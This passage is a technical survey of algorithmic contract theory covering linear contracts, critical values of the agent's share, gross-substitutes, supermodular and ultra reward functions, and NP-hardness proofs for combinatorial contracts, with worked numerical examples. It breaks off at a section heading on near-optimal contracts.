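# Contracts for multi-step projects with combinations and sequences of hidden actions

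## Paying for results when the work is hidden

In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to carry out a project. The agent bears the cost of the work, while the principal collects the benefit and often sees only the result. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how the principal should pay in that situation. In this literature, a contract is a rule, which the principal fixes in advance, that sets a payment for each result the principal might observe. Sales commissions and sharecropping are old examples.

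*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a website owner who hires a designer through an online freelancing platform. A flat fee pays the designer the same for careful and careless work, and the owner cannot tell how much effort the designer put in. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The owner can instead pay for something measurable, such as growth in visitors or sales, but then the designer's pay depends partly on luck, because these numbers can stall after good work or grow after poor work.

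The mathematical treatment dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) showed when imperfect information about the agent's behaviour lets the principal improve on a contract based only on the project's payoff. Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983) gave a procedure for finding the best contract, which involves computing the cheapest payments that would make the agent take each possible action. In the standard model, the agent takes a single action. Models of multi-step projects keep most of that model but let the agent choose combinations or sequences of actions.

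### The standard model

The agent has n possible actions. Action i costs the agent c_i and leads to outcome j, one of m possible outcomes, with probability q_ij. Outcome j is worth r_j to the principal, so action i brings an expected reward R_i, the average of the r_j weighted by the q_ij. The principal announces a contract, which sets a payment t_j ≥ 0 for each outcome j. The agent then picks an action, which the principal cannot see, an outcome j occurs, and the principal pays t_j.

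T_i denotes the expected payment under action i. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, so the agent's utility is T_i − c_i and the principal's is R_i − T_i. The payments cancel when these are added, leaving R_i − c_i, the welfare of the action. A contract therefore affects welfare only through the action it leads the agent to choose. It also determines how the two parties divide that welfare.

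The agent's best response is the action with the highest T_i − c_i. If several actions tie, in the model the agent chooses the one the principal prefers, because the principal could break the tie with a tiny extra payment. One action always has zero cost, so the agent never loses by accepting a contract.

A client hires a freelancer for a project that is worth 1 to the client if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The freelancer can idle, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2, or work, which costs 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.8. If the two cooperated fully, the freelancer would work, and their combined expected gain would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 from idling.

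Since the client cannot see the work, suppose the client pays t on success and nothing on failure. The freelancer then earns 0.8t − 0.3 on average by working and 0.2t by idling. The freelancer works if 0.8t − 0.3 is at least 0.2t, so t must be at least 0.5. (In general, with two actions, the minimum payment is the extra cost divided by the extra probability of success, here 0.3/0.6.) At t = 0.5 the client expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, twice what the client would get by paying nothing and letting the freelancer idle. The freelancer expects 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The client cannot keep this 0.1 and still get the freelancer to work, because idling under the same contract would also earn 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and working must earn at least as much.

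The freelancer's surplus depends on limited liability, the requirement that money flows only from principal to agent. Without it, the client could sell the project to the freelancer for slightly less than 0.5. The freelancer would then own the full value of success and choose to work, but would barely break even on average, and the client would keep nearly all the surplus. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, dismiss this solution as unrealistic because a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. Other models rule out the sale by assuming that the agent dislikes risk. The work on combinations and sequences of actions uses limited liability.

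### Finding the best contract from a list

With more than two actions, the principal can apply Grossman and Hart's procedure as a series of linear programs. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves large ones quickly. The program for action i looks for payments t_1, …, t_m that

- make the expected payment T_i as small as possible,
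- keep T_i − c_i at least as large as T_k − c_k for every other action k, and
- are never negative.

For each action, the principal solves a program to find the minimum payment, subtracts it from the action's expected reward, and picks the action with the most left over. A program has no solution when the agent could mix other actions at random and get exactly the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. In that case, no payment based on outcomes can make the agent choose the more costly action.

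*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses an example with three actions and outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. The labels in the first column are added here for readability.

| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 / 1 / 7 | Expected reward | Smallest expected payment | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
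| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 / ½ / ½ | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 / ⅙ / ⅚ | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. The outcome worth 1 is more likely under moderate effort than under high effort, so paying for it would reward moderate effort more than high effort.

Applying this logic to more outcomes can produce strange contracts. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with six outcomes worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which the optimal payments are roughly 0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04 and 0. The agent earns the most when the outcome is worth 5 and nothing when it is worth 5.2, the best result. A salesperson paid this way would hide or cancel orders. Calculating the payments also requires knowing every probability exactly, and small errors can change the answer.

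### Paying a fixed share

A linear contract avoids these oddities by paying the agent a fixed share, α, of whatever the project brings in. When a project can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing, the best linear contract earns the principal as much as any other contract could. If a contract pays something on failure and at least as much on success, the principal can subtract the failure payment from both. This saves money without changing the agent's behaviour, which depends only on the gap between the two payments. A contract that pays more for failure than for success does no better than paying nothing. The principal therefore needs to consider only contracts that pay nothing on failure, and any payment on success is a share of the reward. In the freelancer example, α is 0.5.

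This argument works only if failure is worth zero. Suppose a free action yields 1 for certain, and an action costing 4/3 yields 3 for certain. The principal can pay 4/3 for the better outcome and keep 5/3. A linear contract has to offer a share of 2/3 to get the same action, because it also rewards the agent for the 1 that the free action would have yielded, so the principal keeps only 1.

With three or more outcomes, linear contracts generally earn the principal less than the best contract does. In the table above, a share of ¼ is just enough to induce moderate effort and a share of ½ is just enough for high effort. Either way the principal keeps 3, against 3.5 under the best contract. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues proved that with n actions the best contract earns the principal at most n times as much as the best linear one, and they constructed cases where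 the ratio comes arbitrarily close to n. In those cases each action has a vastly larger expected reward than the one before and a cost almost as large as its reward, so any share high enough to induce the next action uses up the gain from it.

Two further bounds grow with the logarithm of the spread in expected rewards or in costs, regardless of the number of actions. If the largest expected reward is a thousand times the smallest, the loss is at most a factor of about 20. So a linear contract does very badly only when the agent has many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously.

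The best-known argument for linear contracts is that they protect the principal against actions the agent might take that the principal doesn't know about. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considered a principal who knows some of the agent's actions but suspects there are others, and who judges each contract by its worst case over everything the agent might be able to do. Suppose the contract gives the agent one third of output, and one of the known actions would earn the agent 400 on average. The agent will choose a different action only if it also earns at least 400 on average. The principal keeps twice what the agent receives, and so expects at least 800 whatever the unknown actions are. For a general share α, the guarantee is (1 − α)/α times the agent's best payoff from the known actions. The principal can be sure only of this minimum payoff to the agent, and Carroll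 proved that no contract uses it to guarantee the principal more than the best linear contract does.

Dütting and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a principal who instead knows each action's cost and expected reward but not the probabilities of the separate outcomes. Carroll's result assumes that the principal chooses a single contract. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, showed that the principal can raise the guarantee, in some cases by an arbitrarily large factor, by drawing the contract at random. The optimal randomization still uses only linear contracts.

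These guarantees can be very low, though. With a share of 0.5, the client in the freelancer example expects 0.4. If the freelancer also knows a shortcut that costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.21, taking it earns the freelancer 0.105, slightly more than working does, and the client's expected gain falls to 0.105. By Carroll's formula, the guarantee at this share is 0.1. Among shares high enough to make working at least as good as idling for the freelancer, the best is roughly 0.61, which guarantees about 0.12. Below 0.5, the freelancer prefers idling to working, and the guarantee is 0.2 × (1 − α), which rises to 0.2 as the share falls to zero. A client who looked only at the worst case would therefore offer no pay and let the freelancer idle. Carroll's theorem is a good reason to prefer a linear contract to a more intricate one when the agent may have unlisted options, but a much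 weaker reason to choose any particular share.

### What makes a contract hard to compute

Much of the research on multi-step projects is about whether a computer can find the best contract in a reasonable time, and it takes its terms from computer science.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. With 50 actions, n³ is 125,000, while an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take over a quadrillion. Solving one linear program per action takes time polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes, so the standard model counts as easy to solve.

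NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" can be checked quickly, even if finding one is hard. One example is deciding whether some of a hundred large numbers add up to exactly a given target. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding up its numbers, but there are more than 10^30 possible selections. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases of a problem, and particular instances may still be easy.

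When the best contract is too hard to compute, a principal may settle for one that is nearly optimal. An algorithm has an approximation ratio of β if the contract it returns always earns the principal at least β times the optimum. The strongest guarantee of this kind is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). The user chooses an error ε, say 0.01, and the algorithm returns a contract that earns at least 1 − ε times the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε.

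In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen studied a company that hires an agent to sell m products, where the outcome is the set of products sold. There are 2ᵐ such sets, so each linear program has 2ᵐ unknown payments. They proved that when the number of actions is not limited, it is NP-hard to approximate the optimal contract within any constant factor.

### From a list to combinations and sequences

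The agent's options also grow exponentially when the agent can take more than one action. A freelancer who may or may not research the market, write a draft, collect feedback and run a test has 4 actions but 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of them. In theory, the principal could treat each set as a single action and proceed as before, but with 30 actions that would mean solving more than a billion linear programs, each with more than a billion constraints.

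An agent who chooses each action after seeing earlier results has far more options than one who picks a set of actions at the start. Suppose each action either passes or fails, and a plan specifies what to try next, or whether to stop, after every possible sequence of results. Three actions allow 8 sets and 244 plans, while four allow 16 sets and 238,145 plans.

Computer scientists first encountered this kind of growth in teams. In 2006 Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan introduced combinatorial agency, in which a principal hires several agents who each choose whether to make an effort, and the result depends on which of them do. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) instead studies a single agent who may take any subset of the available actions at once. The argument for paying only on success also holds in this model, so for a project that succeeds or fails, the principal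 still chooses only one number, α. *Sequential Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2024) then lets the agent act one step at a time, like a recruiter who decides after each interview whether to see another candidate and finally puts forward one of those already seen.

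## The agent picks a set of actions at once

In *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues let the agent take any subset of n available actions. Action i costs c_i, and a set S costs c(S), the sum of its members' costs. If the agent takes S, the project succeeds with probability f(S). Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure 0, so f(S) is also the principal's expected reward, and f is called the reward function. Doing nothing costs nothing and never succeeds, and an extra action never lowers the chance of success.

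At a share of α, an agent who takes the set S expects αf(S) − c(S), and the principal expects (1 − α)f(S). The agent picks the set with the highest αf(S) − c(S), breaking ties in favor of the higher f. If the project has more than two possible outcomes, the same formulas hold with f(S) as the expected reward instead of the success probability, and the methods below find the best linear contract.

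### Each set is a line

For a fixed set S, the agent's expected gain αf(S) − c(S) is a straight line in the share α, with intercept −c(S) and slope f(S). With n actions there are 2ⁿ such lines, and at each share the agent picks the set whose line is highest. The maximum of these lines, called their upper envelope, consists of straight pieces that get steeper as α increases. The agent's best response changes at the corners between pieces, and the shares at these corners are the critical values.

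A higher share never leads the agent to a less rewarding set. Suppose S is a best response at α and T is a best response at a larger share β. Then S earns the agent at least as much as T at α, and T earns at least as much as S at β:

- αf(S) − c(S) ≥ αf(T) − c(T)
- βf(T) − c(T) ≥ βf(S) − c(S)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (β − α)(f(T) − f(S)) ≥ 0, so f(T) is at least f(S). If T has the higher reward, T must also cost more, because otherwise the agent would have preferred it at α.

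At the critical value where the agent moves from S to T, the two lines cross. Setting αf(S) − c(S) equal to αf(T) − c(T) and solving for α gives

α = (c(T) − c(S)) / (f(T) − f(S)).

This is the extra cost divided by the extra probability of success, the same ratio that gave the freelancer's minimum payment.

Between two critical values, the agent chooses the same set of actions, so a higher share only pays the agent more and lowers the principal's expected gain. At the next critical value, the gain jumps because the agent switches to a set with a higher expected reward. The best share is therefore zero or a critical value. The principal can search a finite list instead of all numbers between 0 and 1, but the list can have as many as 2ⁿ − 1 entries.

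### Two examples with three actions

*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025), a survey of the field, gives an example with three actions that raise the chance of success by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The reward function is additive, so each action contributes the same amount whatever else the agent does. The agent can therefore decide on each action separately, and takes action i once α reaches c_i/f({i}). With n actions there are at most n critical values of α, and in this example they are 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5.

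| Share | Agent's set | Chance of success | Agent's expected gain | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | {1} | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | {1, 2} | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4/5 | {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The principal does best by offering a share of 0.5, and the agent then leaves out action 3. That action adds 0.5 to the expected reward at a cost of 0.4, so the two parties together would gain 0.1 from it. But the principal cannot pay for action 3 separately and would have to raise the share on the whole project from 0.5 to 0.8 to get it. This would cost the principal 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the expected reward from actions 1 and 2, more than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 the principal would keep of what action 3 adds.

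In Feldman's other example, two of the three actions overlap. Action 1 alone succeeds with probability 0.25 and action 2 alone with probability 0.5, but together they reach only 0.55. Action 3 adds 0.25 to the success probability of any set. The actions cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125, respectively. Action 1 could be a quick proofread, action 2 a thorough edit that catches most of the same errors, and action 3 an unrelated task such as designing a cover.

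| Critical value | What the agent does | New set | Chance of success | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Takes action 1 | {1} | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| 0.1 | Replaces action 1 with action 2 | {2} | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | Takes action 1 again | {1, 2} | 0.55 | 0.4125 |
| 0.5 | Takes action 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 0.8 | 0.40 |

At a share of 0.1, the proofread alone and the edit alone each earn the agent 0.0125, and the agent picks the edit because it is better for the principal. Adding the proofread to the edit would raise the chance of success by only 0.05, which is worth 0.005 to the agent, less than the 0.0125 that proofreading costs. At a share of 0.25, the same increase is worth exactly 0.0125, and the agent starts proofreading again.

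The best share is 0.1. A higher share can make the agent drop an action, even though it never lowers the overall chance of success. Because an action can enter the agent's chosen set and later leave it as the share rises, the number of critical values can exceed the number of actions.

### Listing the critical values

If the principal can compute the agent's best response to any given share, a short recursive procedure finds every critical value between a lower share L and an upper share R:

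1. Compute the best responses at L and R. If they are the same set, there is no critical value between them.
2. If they differ, use the formula above to find the share M at which the two sets' lines cross.
3. Compute the best response at M. If it is the same set as at R, then M is the only critical value in the range.
4. If it is some other set, split the range at M and repeat the procedure on each part.

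If a third set is the best response at M, splitting the range at M leaves at least one critical value in each part. The third set's line passes above the point where the other two lines cross, so the upper envelope leaves the lower set's line before M and joins the upper set's line after M.

In the proofreading example, the agent does nothing at a share of 0 and takes all three actions at a share of 1. The agent's payoff lines for these two choices cross at a share of 0.175/0.8, or about 0.219. The best response there is action 2 alone, so the search splits the range at that point. In the lower part, the lines for doing nothing and for action 2 cross at 0.075, where the best response is action 1. Splitting again gives the critical values 0.05 and 0.1. In the upper part, the lines for action 2 and for all three actions cross at about 0.458, where the best response is actions 1 and 2. Splitting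 there gives the critical values 0.25 and 0.5. The search takes nine best-response calculations to find the four critical values.

In general, k critical values take 2k + 1 calculations, as Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues (2023), in *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs*, showed. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur (2023), in *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes*, arrived at the same procedure at about the same time, and pointed out that researchers in sensitivity analysis had long known it as the Eisner–Severance technique. (Feldman's survey has two misprints that matter to anyone programming the method. One passage prints the formula for the critical value upside down, and the stopping test compares the best response at M with the set at L instead of the set at R.)

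The procedure finds the best contract in polynomial time if the agent's best response is easy to compute and the number of critical values grows no faster than a power of n. The 2021 paper by Dütting and colleagues also required a fast way to get from one critical value to the next, which the recursive procedure makes unnecessary.

The list of critical values can be long even when the agent's best response is easy to compute. The 2023 paper by Dütting and colleagues includes a model in which the agent pairs resources with tasks, and each resource can serve only one task. Computing the best response is then a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly, but the number of critical values can grow faster than any power of the number of possible pairings. Listing every critical value therefore takes too long, though this doesn't prove that the best contract is hard to find. *Combinatorial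 Contracts Through Demand Types* (Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) reports that listing critical values is still the only known technique for computing exactly optimal contracts efficiently in this model.

### Value queries and demand queries

Writing down f in full takes 2ⁿ numbers, so an algorithm that reads all of them is too slow. Researchers instead count the queries about f that an algorithm makes. A value query returns f(S) for a given set S. A demand query takes a price p_i for each action and returns a set S that maximises f(S) minus the total price of the actions in S.

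Demand queries come from the study of auctions, where f(S) is what a bundle of goods is worth to a buyer. They are useful here because the agent's problem has the same form. Dividing αf(S) − c(S) by α gives f(S) − c(S)/α without changing which set is best. The agent's best response is therefore the bundle a buyer would choose if each action i had the price c_i/α. Raising the share α lowers all the prices by the same factor.

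Demand queries are more powerful than value queries. A modest number of demand queries can always replace a value query, but for many kinds of reward function there is no known fast way to answer a demand query with value queries alone. The efficient algorithms below are for reward functions where such a way exists.

Even value queries require someone to know how likely the project is to succeed under any combination of actions, including combinations that nobody has tried. The theory covers how many queries the principal needs to make, but not how the principal would get the answers.

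### Actions that can replace one another

A reward function f is submodular if an action adds the same or less reward when the agent takes more of the other actions. Formally, for any set S contained in a set T and any action j outside T, adding j to S raises f by at least as much as adding j to T. The proofreading example is submodular because an edit makes a proofread less useful.

Gross substitutes functions are a strict subclass of submodular functions. With such a function, a buyer has no reason to give up some goods because others become more expensive. More precisely, if the buyer demands a set S at some prices and any of those prices rise, then some set that the buyer demands at the new prices still contains every member of S whose price did not change.

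Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that a buyer keeps an action when only the price of another action rises. The 2021 paper by Dütting and colleagues has an example in which actions 1 and 2 succeed with probability 0.3 each and 0.5 together, while any set that contains action 3 succeeds with probability 0.6. Suppose the prices are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.31. The buyer takes actions 1 and 2, for a gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the price of action 1 rises to 0.2, the gain from that pair falls to 0.2, and the buyer switches to action 3 alone for a gain of 0.29. The buyer drops action 2, whose price has not changed, because it was competitive with action 3 only in combination with action 1.

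When f is gross substitutes, a greedy procedure answers every demand query. It starts with the empty set, repeatedly adds the action that increases f the most, net of its price, and stops when no remaining action brings a positive gain. This takes at most about n²/2 value queries. Feldman notes that, conversely, f is gross substitutes if the greedy procedure gives the right answer at all prices. In the example with action 3 at the original prices, the greedy procedure takes action 3 first for a gain of 0.29 and stops, missing the gain of 0.3 from actions 1 and 2.

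The greedy procedure also makes the model of the agent more believable. When a project satisfies gross substitutes, the agent can find the best set of actions by repeatedly adding the most worthwhile remaining action until none is worth its cost, without comparing every possible set.

The other requirement is a short list of critical values. Dütting and colleagues proved that a gross-substitutes function with n actions has at most n(n + 1)/2 of them. With 30 actions, there are at most 465 critical values but over a billion possible sets of actions.

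The proof first raises every cost by a tiny random amount. With probability 1, this removes coincidences such as two actions with equal costs or two unrelated ties at the same share. If the amounts are small enough, the change cannot reduce the number of critical values, so an upper limit on that number for the adjusted costs also holds for the original ones.

Without coincidences, the greedy procedure faces at most one tie at any critical value. There are two cases:

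- **One action's gain is exactly zero.** Just below the critical value the agent leaves this action out, and at the critical value the agent takes it. Nothing else changes.
- **Two actions tie for the next place.** A higher share favours the more expensive of the two, so the procedure picks the cheaper one just below the critical value and the more expensive one at it.

When two actions are tied, the definition of gross substitutes ensures that the agent's other choices stay the same. Raising the price of the more expensive action slightly has the same effect on the greedy procedure as moving to a share just below the critical value. No other price has changed, so the agent keeps all the other actions. Raising the price of the cheaper action by the same amount then restores the original tie, and the agent again keeps all the others. The sets on the two sides of the critical value can therefore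 differ only in the two tied actions. Since the cost of the agent's set rises with the share, the more expensive action either joins the set or replaces the cheaper one as the share rises past the critical value.

We can rank the actions by cost, from 1 for the cheapest to n for the most expensive, and add up the ranks of the actions in the agent's set. This sum goes up when an action joins the set or when a more expensive action replaces a cheaper one. The sum is a whole number that starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, so it can increase at most that many times.

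In the proofreading example, the sum goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and then 6. That is four steps, and the limit allows six. The limit cannot be much lower in general, because some gross-substitutes functions have a number of critical values proportional to n².

The argument does not extend to submodular functions outside this class. Dütting and colleagues constructed such a function for which every non-empty set is the best response at some share, and they proved that finding the best contract for submodular rewards is NP-hard.

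### Actions that reinforce one another

A reward function is supermodular if each action adds at least as much to the reward when the agent takes more of the other actions. Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues give the example of a health-care start-up that hires a consultancy to train a prediction model. The team that trains the model gets better results if another team has cleaned the data. Similarly, architects and engineers each contribute little to a finished office without the other.

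Suppose cleaning the data costs 0.1 and training the model costs 0.2. Cleaning alone succeeds with probability 0.1, training alone with probability 0.2, and both together with probability 0.8. Neither action is worth taking alone at any share below 1. The agent does nothing until the share reaches 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and then takes both actions, which gives the principal 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

With supermodular rewards, an agent never abandons a step when its share rises. Dütting and colleagues proved this in a 2023 paper, even for submodular costs, meaning that an action may cost the agent less as it takes more of the others. This can happen when several tasks use the same computer or newly learned skill.

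Let S be the best response at some share and T the best response at a higher share. If several sets tie at the higher share, T is the largest. Suppose S contains some actions that T does not, and call them R. At the lower share, the agent found it worthwhile to add R to the actions that S and T have in common, since otherwise the agent would have left R out.

At the higher share, the agent could add R to T, which includes all the common actions and possibly more. Because the rewards are supermodular, adding R to T raises the chance of success by at least as much as adding R to the common actions alone. Because the costs are submodular, it also costs no more. The agent now receives a larger share of the reward, so adding R is at least as worthwhile as it was at the lower share. T is therefore not the largest best response, which is a contradiction, so T must contain every action in S.

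As the share rises from 0 to 1, the agent's set can therefore only grow. It gains at least one action at every critical value, so there are at most n critical values.

The greedy procedure fails in this setting. At a share of 0.5, the consultancy would lose 0.05 by only cleaning the data and 0.1 by only training the model. The procedure would therefore stop without choosing either action, although doing both earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. But maximising a supermodular function is the same as minimising a submodular one, for which there are polynomial-time algorithms, so the principal can find the best contract in polynomial time.

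### Rewards with both features

Real projects often combine substitutes and complements. For example, two sources of data may be substitutes for each other, while each makes a training run more useful. *Ultra Efficient Contracts* (Feldman and Yashin, 2025) extended the method to ultra functions, a class that includes all gross-substitutes functions and some functions with complementary actions.

A function is ultra if, at any prices, a greedy procedure finds the best set of each size. The procedure starts with the empty set and keeps adding the action with the largest gain, even when that gain is negative, until it has included all n actions. For an ultra function, the best of the sets produced along the way, including the empty one, answers the demand query.

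In the consultancy example with a share of 0.5, the procedure first adds data cleaning, at a loss of 0.05. Training the model then brings a gain of 0.15, because it now raises the chance of success by 0.7 at a cost of 0.2. The net gain is 0.1, and the procedure has found the best set, which the ordinary greedy procedure missed.

Any function that depends only on how many actions the agent takes is ultra. One example is a project that needs any two of three actions to succeed. The second action the agent takes is essential and the third adds nothing, so the function is neither submodular nor supermodular. A monotone function is gross substitutes exactly when it is submodular and ultra.

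But some supermodular functions are not ultra. Suppose each of three actions alone succeeds with probability 0.2. The probability rises to 0.4 for action 1 with either of the others, 0.6 for actions 2 and 3 together, and 0.8 for all three. If action 1 costs slightly less than the others, the greedy procedure adds it first and can then only reach a pair with probability 0.4, although the best pair, actions 2 and 3, has probability 0.6.

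Feldman and Yashin proved that ultra functions also have at most on the order of n² critical values. They then added a cost that depends only on the number of actions, such as an overhead for managing more tasks, to the actions' individual costs. The best response is still easy to compute, because sets of the same size have the same overhead, so the overhead does not affect which of them is best. Counting the critical values is harder. To do this, they capped the number of actions that could contribute to the reward, counted the critical values under each cap, and combined the results.

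A budget-additive reward function adds up the contributions of the actions until the total reaches a ceiling. Finding the best contract for such rewards is NP-hard when each action has its own cost, but takes polynomial time when the total cost depends only on the number of actions.

### A map of prices

Separate proofs showed that critical values are few for gross-substitutes, supermodular and ultra functions. Baldwin and colleagues replaced these proofs with a single geometric argument, using a theory of consumer demand that Baldwin and Klemperer published in 2019.

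Each list of prices for the n actions is a point in n-dimensional space. The space divides into regions, and the buyer demands the same set throughout each region. The regions meet along flat boundaries called facets, where the buyer is indifferent between the two neighbouring sets. At a share of α, the agent acts like a buyer facing the prices c_1/α, …, c_n/α. As α rises from 0 to 1, this point moves along a straight line from infinitely far away to (c_1, …, c_n). The agent's best response changes each time the line crosses a facet, so the number of critical values equals the number of crossings.

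With two actions, the space is a plane. In the consultancy example, the regions where the buyer demands nothing and where the buyer demands both actions meet along the line p_1 + p_2 = 0.8. The contract line reaches this boundary when 0.1/α + 0.2/α = 0.8, which again gives α = 0.375. In the proofreading example, the buyer is indifferent between action 1 and action 2 when p_2 − p_1 = 0.25, and the contract line crosses that boundary at α = 0.1.

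The direction of a facet shows how demand changes there. In the equation p_1 + p_2 = 0.8, p_1 and p_2 have the same sign because both actions enter or leave together. In p_2 − p_1 = 0.25, they have opposite signs because one action replaces the other. In general, each facet is perpendicular to a vector of n numbers, with 1 for each action that joins, −1 for each action that leaves and 0 for the rest. A demand type is the class of all reward functions whose facets are all perpendicular to vectors from a given collection.

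Baldwin and colleagues used this to define a new class, All Substitutes and Complements (ASC). At each facet of an ASC function, either a group of actions of any size joins or leaves together, or one action replaces another. The class contains all gross-substitutes, supermodular and ultra functions. It also contains functions that belong to none of these three classes, such as one in which three actions succeed with probability 0.1 each, each pair with probability 0.15 or 0.2, and all three together with certainty.

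The rank-sum argument works for the whole class. After a small adjustment to the costs, the contract line crosses one facet at a time. The agent's total cost rises with the share, so at each crossing the agent either adds actions or replaces one action with a more expensive one. Both changes raise the sum of the ranks, so there are again at most n(n + 1)/2 critical values.

| Reward functions | Possible changes at a facet | Most critical values | Fast way to compute the best response |
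|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One action joins or leaves | n | Check each action separately |
| Gross substitutes | One action joins or leaves, or one replaces another | n(n + 1)/2 | Greedy procedure |
| Supermodular | A group joins or leaves together | n | Submodular minimisation |
| Ultra | A group joins or leaves together, or one action replaces another | n(n + 1)/2 | Greedy procedure run to the end |
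| ASC | A group joins or leaves together, or one action replaces another | n(n + 1)/2 | Known for some subclasses |

A short list of critical values is not enough if the best response is hard to compute. Baldwin and colleagues did not provide a fast way to compute it for all ASC functions, but they did for demand types with a short list of possible vectors. Their algorithm starts at prices so high that the buyer demands nothing, then moves the prices to their target values one at a time, reaching the best response after n moves. Each move changes the demanded set by at most one vector from the list, so the algorithm only compares the current set with the few sets that one such change can reach.

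This gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the best contract when at most two actions change at each facet, whether they join together, leave together or swap. Functions with this property can describe the project with interchangeable data sources and complementary training runs. The method does not extend to all ASC functions, because a group of any size can join at once, so the list of possible vectors is exponentially long.

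Baldwin and colleagues conjecture that ASC is the largest class of its kind with few critical values, among those that treat all actions alike and keep the same kinds of change as the number of actions grows. The rank-sum argument fails once two actions can replace two others. For example, if five actions cost 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, replacing the third and fourth with the first and fifth raises the total cost from 24 to 34 but lowers the sum of the ranks from 7 to 6.

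The paper uses swaps like this to make the agent's sets behave like a binary counter, so that the number of facets the contract line crosses is exponential in the square root of n. This is not a proof, because the functions may have other facets, away from the contract line, that the class does not allow.

The geometric method is also of little use for some common submodular functions, such as coverage functions, in which each action covers certain items and the reward is the total value of the items covered at least once. Baldwin and colleagues showed that any demand type containing all coverage functions must allow almost every possible change at a facet, including swaps between groups of any size. Such a broad demand type places no useful limit on how often the agent's best response can change.

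## When the best set-based contract is hard to find

The principal can list the critical values only when there are few of them. With submodular rewards, the agent can drop an action and resume it many times as its share of the reward rises, so there can be as many critical values as non-empty sets of actions.

The proofread and the edit from the earlier example already go through all three of their non-empty sets, at shares of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The 2021 paper by Dütting and colleagues has a construction that repeats such a sequence each time it adds an action. Suppose the proofread and the edit bring 50 times as much as before at the same costs, so that their critical values fall to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. Now add a third action that costs 2.75 and brings 275 by itself. It does nearly everything the other two do, so next to it they add only their original amounts: 0.25, 0.5, or 0.55 for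 both. (Dividing every reward and cost by 275.55 turns the rewards into probabilities.)

At a share of about 0.011, the agent drops the proofread and the edit and takes only the third action. At 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, the agent repeats the earlier sequence while also taking the third action. This gives seven critical values, one for each non-empty subset of the three actions. Each further action doubles the number of critical values and adds one, so n actions can have 2ⁿ − 1.

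A list this long rules out only the method of checking every critical value. The proof that the problem is NP-hard uses projects with at most two critical values.

### Subset sum inside a contract

The subset-sum problem, the earlier example of a problem in NP, is to decide whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to exactly a target Z. The 2021 paper turns any instance of it into a contract problem by making each number x an action that brings a reward of x and costs x/Z². The total reward is capped at Z, which makes the reward function budget-additive and therefore submodular.

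In an example with the numbers 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 10, the actions cost 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. At a share of 0.01, the agent breaks even on any set whose rewards add up to 10 or less, and loses money on any set that goes over. The agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so it takes the actions with rewards 4 and 6. The principal keeps 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and no other share gives the principal more.

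If the 4 is replaced with a 5, no selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 10. At a share of 0.01, the agent takes 3 and 6, and the principal keeps 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. At a share of 0.02, the agent is willing to take 5 and 6, which overshoot the ceiling of 10, and the principal keeps 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the best share is now 0.02.

The same is true of any list of numbers that are each below Z but add up to more than Z. The best share is 1/Z² if some selection adds up to the target exactly, and higher if none does. A fast algorithm for finding the best contract would therefore solve subset sum, which is NP-hard.

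The agent's own decision is the hard part here. To respond to a share of 1/Z², the agent has to find the selection that comes closest to the target without going over. The model assumes that the agent always finds the best response, which in these cases means solving a problem for which nobody has a fast algorithm.

### Near-optimal contracts can be hard to find too

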